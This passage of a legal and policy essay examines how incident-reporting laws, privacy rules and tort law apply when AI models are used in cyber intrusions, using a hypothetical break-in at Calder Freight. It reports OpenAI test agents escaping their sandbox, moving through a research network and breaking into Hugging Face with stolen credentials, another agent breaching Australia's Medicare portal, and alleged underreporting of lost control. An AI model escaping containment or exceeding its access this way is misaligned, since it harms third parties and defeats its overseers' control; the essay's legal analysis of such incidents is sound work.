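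The intrusion at Calder Freight is far too small to be a reportable incident. Most of the definition depends on "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A billion-dollar attack might fall outside the reporting duty because criminals supervised the model, as GTG-1002's operators did. An unattended system like exploit_agent would fit the wording better if it did that much damage.

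The remaining critical incidents are deaths or injuries that follow the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, and some cases where a model deceives its developer. None of these categories covers a customer who uses a working model to steal from a haulage company.

SB 53 can still affect everyday misuse through the frameworks that large developers publish. A large developer that does not comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, even if nobody was harmed. If a framework promised monitoring for attackers and the company quietly stopped it, the state's Attorney General could sue. However, the company writes the framework itself, so it can make its promises vague and easier to keep.

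New York's RAISE Act has almost the same definitions but a much shorter reporting deadline. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the Act, a developer must report a critical incident within 72 hours of when it determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred. The starting date is 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Victims cannot sue under the Act, according to the insurance publisher IRMI, so enforcement depends on New York's Attorney General. The Attorney General announced a dedicated AI unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a law with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

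The EU's AI Act covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider of such a model must assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, lists offensive cyber capability among the risks to assess. It also sets deadlines for these reports: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

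| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 |
| Training threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
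| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Intrusion directed by a customer | Almost never reportable | Almost never reportable | Possibly reportable if the harm is serious |

The New York penalties come from the legislative tracker BillTrack50.

The European answer in the last row is less certain than the American ones. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, which include serious harm to health or property, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The definition does not require a billion dollars in damage or an absence of human supervision, so a customer's attack on a hospital could qualify. But it does require an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system, and a provider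 could argue that a model that did what its user asked has not malfunctioned. The break-in at Calder Freight would probably be too minor to qualify in any case.

Neither American law would have required Anthropic to disclose GTG-1002, even if both had been in force in September 2025. Providers' threat reports remain largely voluntary. The Cyber Resilience Act does not require them either, because it concerns attacks on flaws in a company's own products.

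### Reading, keeping and handing over messages

To detect criminal use, a provider has to monitor messages, usually with software. In the United States, the federal Wiretap Act prohibits intercepting electronic communications, with exceptions when one party consents or when a service is protecting its own rights or property. A chatbot's provider can also argue that it is a party to the conversation. If its terms of service disclose the monitoring, it has a strong defense against claims by its own customers.

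A provider is in a weaker legal position when its model runs inside another company's product. California law generally requires consent from everyone in a confidential conversation, and someone who calls a shop's automated assistant may not know which company's model is processing the call. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal judge let callers sue Google over AI it had supplied to other firms' call centres, because Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes. The judge did not decide who would win, and the case was not about detecting intrusions, but it gives providers a reason to require their business customers to tell users about the monitoring.

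In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company process personal data for a "legitimate interest" if the processing is necessary and the user's rights do not outweigh that interest. Examples in the preamble include preventing fraud and protecting networks. The legitimate-interest rule is a stronger justification for automated checks on all traffic than for employees reading ordinary conversations. When a business customer decides how to use its own users' data, the provider normally acts on that customer's instructions, so the contract also has to allow monitoring for the provider's own purposes.

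The GDPR lets a company keep personal data only as long as it needs the data, but doesn't set a number of days. A provider could probably justify keeping all users' logs for 30 days, and those of flagged accounts for longer, more easily than keeping all logs for a year. The United States has no general federal limit, although the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises. Old logs can also end up in unrelated disputes. For several months in 2025, the court hearing The New York Times's copyright suit made OpenAI preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted.

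In the United States, a provider will find it harder to justify volunteering users' messages to the police than reading them. Where the Stored Communications Act of 1986 applies, a provider may volunteer the contents if the user has consented, if disclosure protects the provider's own rights or property, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. It may also pass on evidence of a crime that it obtained inadvertently, but evidence found through a deliberate search would hardly qualify. An attack on a hospital might count as an emergency. For the theft of Calder Freight's payroll records, the provider would have to rely on consent given through its terms of service or on the need to protect its own systems from the criminals' abuse. Otherwise the police would generally need a warrant to get the messages.

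The Act allows a service to give account records, such as names and network addresses, to anyone except a government, unless one of the exceptions applies. A provider could therefore send the intruders' addresses to a victim, such as Calder Freight's IT manager, more freely than to the FBI. However, Congress wrote these rules for email and remote data storage, and courts have not settled how far they apply to a conversation with a model.

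European law is more permissive on this point. The GDPR's preamble treats reporting a possible crime to the authorities as a legitimate interest, unless a duty of secrecy forbids it. Sending the same data to police outside the EU requires a further legal basis. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, services that store users' content must report suspected offences that threaten someone's life or safety. It is uncertain whether a chatbot counts as such a service. Even if it does, an ordinary theft of business data would not trigger the duty.

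A law that forced American providers to search for intruders would create a constitutional problem. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, but it does not apply to a company that chooses to search its own service. If the government required the search, defendants could argue that the company had acted as the government's agent without a warrant. Congress avoided this problem for child sexual abuse material by requiring companies to report what they find but not to look for it. It could write a similar rule for intrusion, though a provider that did not want to find intrusions could then search less.

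### If Calder Freight sues the provider

Calder Freight could sue the criminals if it could find them, but the provider is easier to find and has more money. Courts have given little direct guidance on what a provider owes the victim of a customer's intrusion, so both sides in a suit against the provider would have to argue by analogy to other kinds of cases.

In a negligence claim, Calder Freight would first have to show that the provider owed it a duty of care. American law generally does not require a company to protect strangers from other people's crimes, but courts make exceptions when the company's own conduct creates the danger. A provider that regularly publishes reports on intruders would also struggle to argue that the next one was unforeseeable.

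Judge Learned Hand proposed a well-known test of reasonable care in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that better monitoring would cost a provider $3 million a year, including the legitimate work it interrupts, and would block 50 intrusions that cost the victims $100,000 each. It would save $5 million, so the provider ought to have it. But if 30 of those 50 attackers would have succeeded with an open-weight model instead, it saves only $2 million, and the provider can reasonably do without it.

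Calder Freight would also have to show that these criminals would probably have failed without the model. The best evidence would be in the provider's logs, which the provider might have deleted. Many American states bar negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses. Encrypted files might count as damaged property, but a week of cancelled deliveries probably would not.

Product liability can make a company pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the company was careful. Calder Freight would argue that a model without adequate safeguards is defective. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over the chatbot app Character.AI after a teenager's suicide, which weakened the old objection that software is not a product. A newer objection, described in the National Law Review, is that a design-defect claim normally identifies a faulty design and a feasible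 alternative, but developers often cannot trace a model's answer to specific programming. That objection is weaker here, since Calder Freight could point to a missing safeguard that a competitor already uses. The provider's better defence is that the model worked as intended and a criminal misused it.

Plaintiffs have also accused OpenAI of failing to warn users about ChatGPT's effects on them. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) calls this one of several untested theories. It does not fit intrusion well, because the intruder already knows the danger.

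The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software sold after 9 December 2026. If a defect contributed to the harm, a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. But only individuals can claim under it, so Calder Freight could not.

Aiding an offence is a more serious accusation and much harder to prove. Under federal criminal law, a helper must intend the crime to succeed. In a civil case about terrorism, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided an attack merely by providing their usual services to the group behind it. A provider would compare itself with those companies. Calder Freight could reply that a coding agent does some of the attacker's work, whereas the social media companies mostly carried other people's posts. Even so, the provider usually does not know about the particular attack.

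A provider that knowingly leaves an intruder's account open could be accused of aiding the crime. If it is watching for a few days to identify the victims, it has a good defense, because its purpose is to stop the crime. Its defense would be weaker if it kept the account open for the subscription fees. If the provider watched for too long and did not warn Calder Freight, a negligence claim would be more realistic than one for aiding the crime.

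Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. The provider could argue that the criminals supplied the instructions and the model only processed them. The argument against immunity seems stronger to me, because the protection does not cover material that the service helped to create, and the model wrote the exploit. If an agent also ran the exploit, the claim would concern an action rather than a publication. Section 230 does not block federal criminal charges. It also protects services that block objectionable material in good faith, which may help a provider sued by a customer whose work it mistakenly blocked.

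The closest parallels so far involve other crimes. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes a suit by a woman whose former partner allegedly used GPT-4o to write false psychological reports about her and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. She argues that the model let him produce convincing documents faster and in greater numbers than he otherwise could have. Calder Freight could make the same argument about uplift. Florida's suit against OpenAI combines claims of negligence, strict liability and public nuisance (National Law Review, 2026). A ruling in either case could help victims of intrusions, although courts tend to be more willing to compensate injuries to people than a company's lost income.

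### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models escaped the test environment, whose only route to the internet was an internal service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, might hold the answers to their test, and broke into it, partly with stolen credentials.

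Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions, stopped the intrusion on its own and made it public on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, and announced the connection on 21 July. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

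State officials reacted quickly. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced a joint demand by 15 states on 3 August. Alabama and California later issued subpoenas, and California sued on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

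The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights shared by a whole community. The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, take any profits from the alleged violations, and fine each of the two defendants up to $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total at most $400,000. They could be much larger if the court counted each misled customer as a separate violation, but the ordered changes would probably matter more to OpenAI than the money.

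OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said in a statement to the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He added that the company had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The first point may be true, but it is a weak defence to a claim of foreseeability, since OpenAI should have expected a problem familiar to the whole industry. The improvements are a better argument against a broad court order, but they do not answer the allegation that OpenAI misled people before July.

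### Without a human attacker

In the Calder Freight case, a provider can blame a customer who broke its rules, but OpenAI had no such customer in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI chose the task, turned off the filters and controlled the test environment, so the case does not raise the question of whether it had to protect strangers from somebody else's crime. Uplift is not an issue either, because there was no attacker who might have used another model. Section 230 offers OpenAI little help. OpenAI could also read its own agents' logs without intruding on a customer's privacy.

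A charge against OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would be difficult because nobody appears to have intended the break-in. A charge against the tester whose agent strayed would be difficult for the same reason. Civil claims are therefore more promising, especially those about OpenAI's public statements, which do not depend on whether a model can intend anything.

The reporting laws work badly for this kind of incident. KQED reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach and that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The first point is probably right, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The second goes too far, because the exclusion applies only when a model deceives its developer to defeat controls in a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. If the agents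 deceived OpenAI while escaping, the state could argue that the exclusion did not apply, though it would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

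SB 53 would probably not have helped, because the incident was too small to require a report. The law's 15-day reporting deadline also starts only when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly reports later. Even if California had received a report, it might not have reached the Australian government. SB 53 lets state officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. A duty to tell the system's owner directly would have been more useful to Australia and Hugging Face.

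Four advocacy groups want the courts to go further than California's suit does. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with three other organisations, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. It cites many incidents, including the Australian breach, and argues that the companies have no reliable way to control their models. The groups' case will be harder to prove than California's because they have to show that five companies with different records are all breaking the law, while California's suit concerns one company and can draw on that company's admissions.

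### Government control over releases

All these laws apply after a company has released or tested a model. In June 2026 the US government began to intervene before or soon after release. An executive order of 2 June directed national security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the order also directed them to design a scheme for developers to submit unreleased models voluntarily. The government would get access up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

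Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used its export powers to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order targeted foreign nationals, but a provider that does not know its users' nationalities cannot easily exclude only the foreign ones. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. In the meantime, OpenAI had confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

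Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the administration is, in practice, licensing AI models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion in June. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. A developer that declines to take part therefore cannot know how the government might respond.

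There is a reasonable case for intervening early, because a lawsuit cannot recover every copy of a stolen database and a small company may not survive long enough to win one. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but the article also calls the June intervention "arbitrary" and "post-hoc". The criticism is fair. The government has reason to keep test details secret if attackers could learn from them, but that does not explain why it has withheld the procedure, the criteria for failing a model and any means of appeal.

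Government approval would not necessarily protect a provider from Calder Freight's lawsuit. In American negligence law, compliance with official safety rules usually counts as evidence of reasonable care but does not prove it conclusively. A provider could tell the jury that the government had tested its model, but if the test and its results were classified, it might be unable to say what the government had found.
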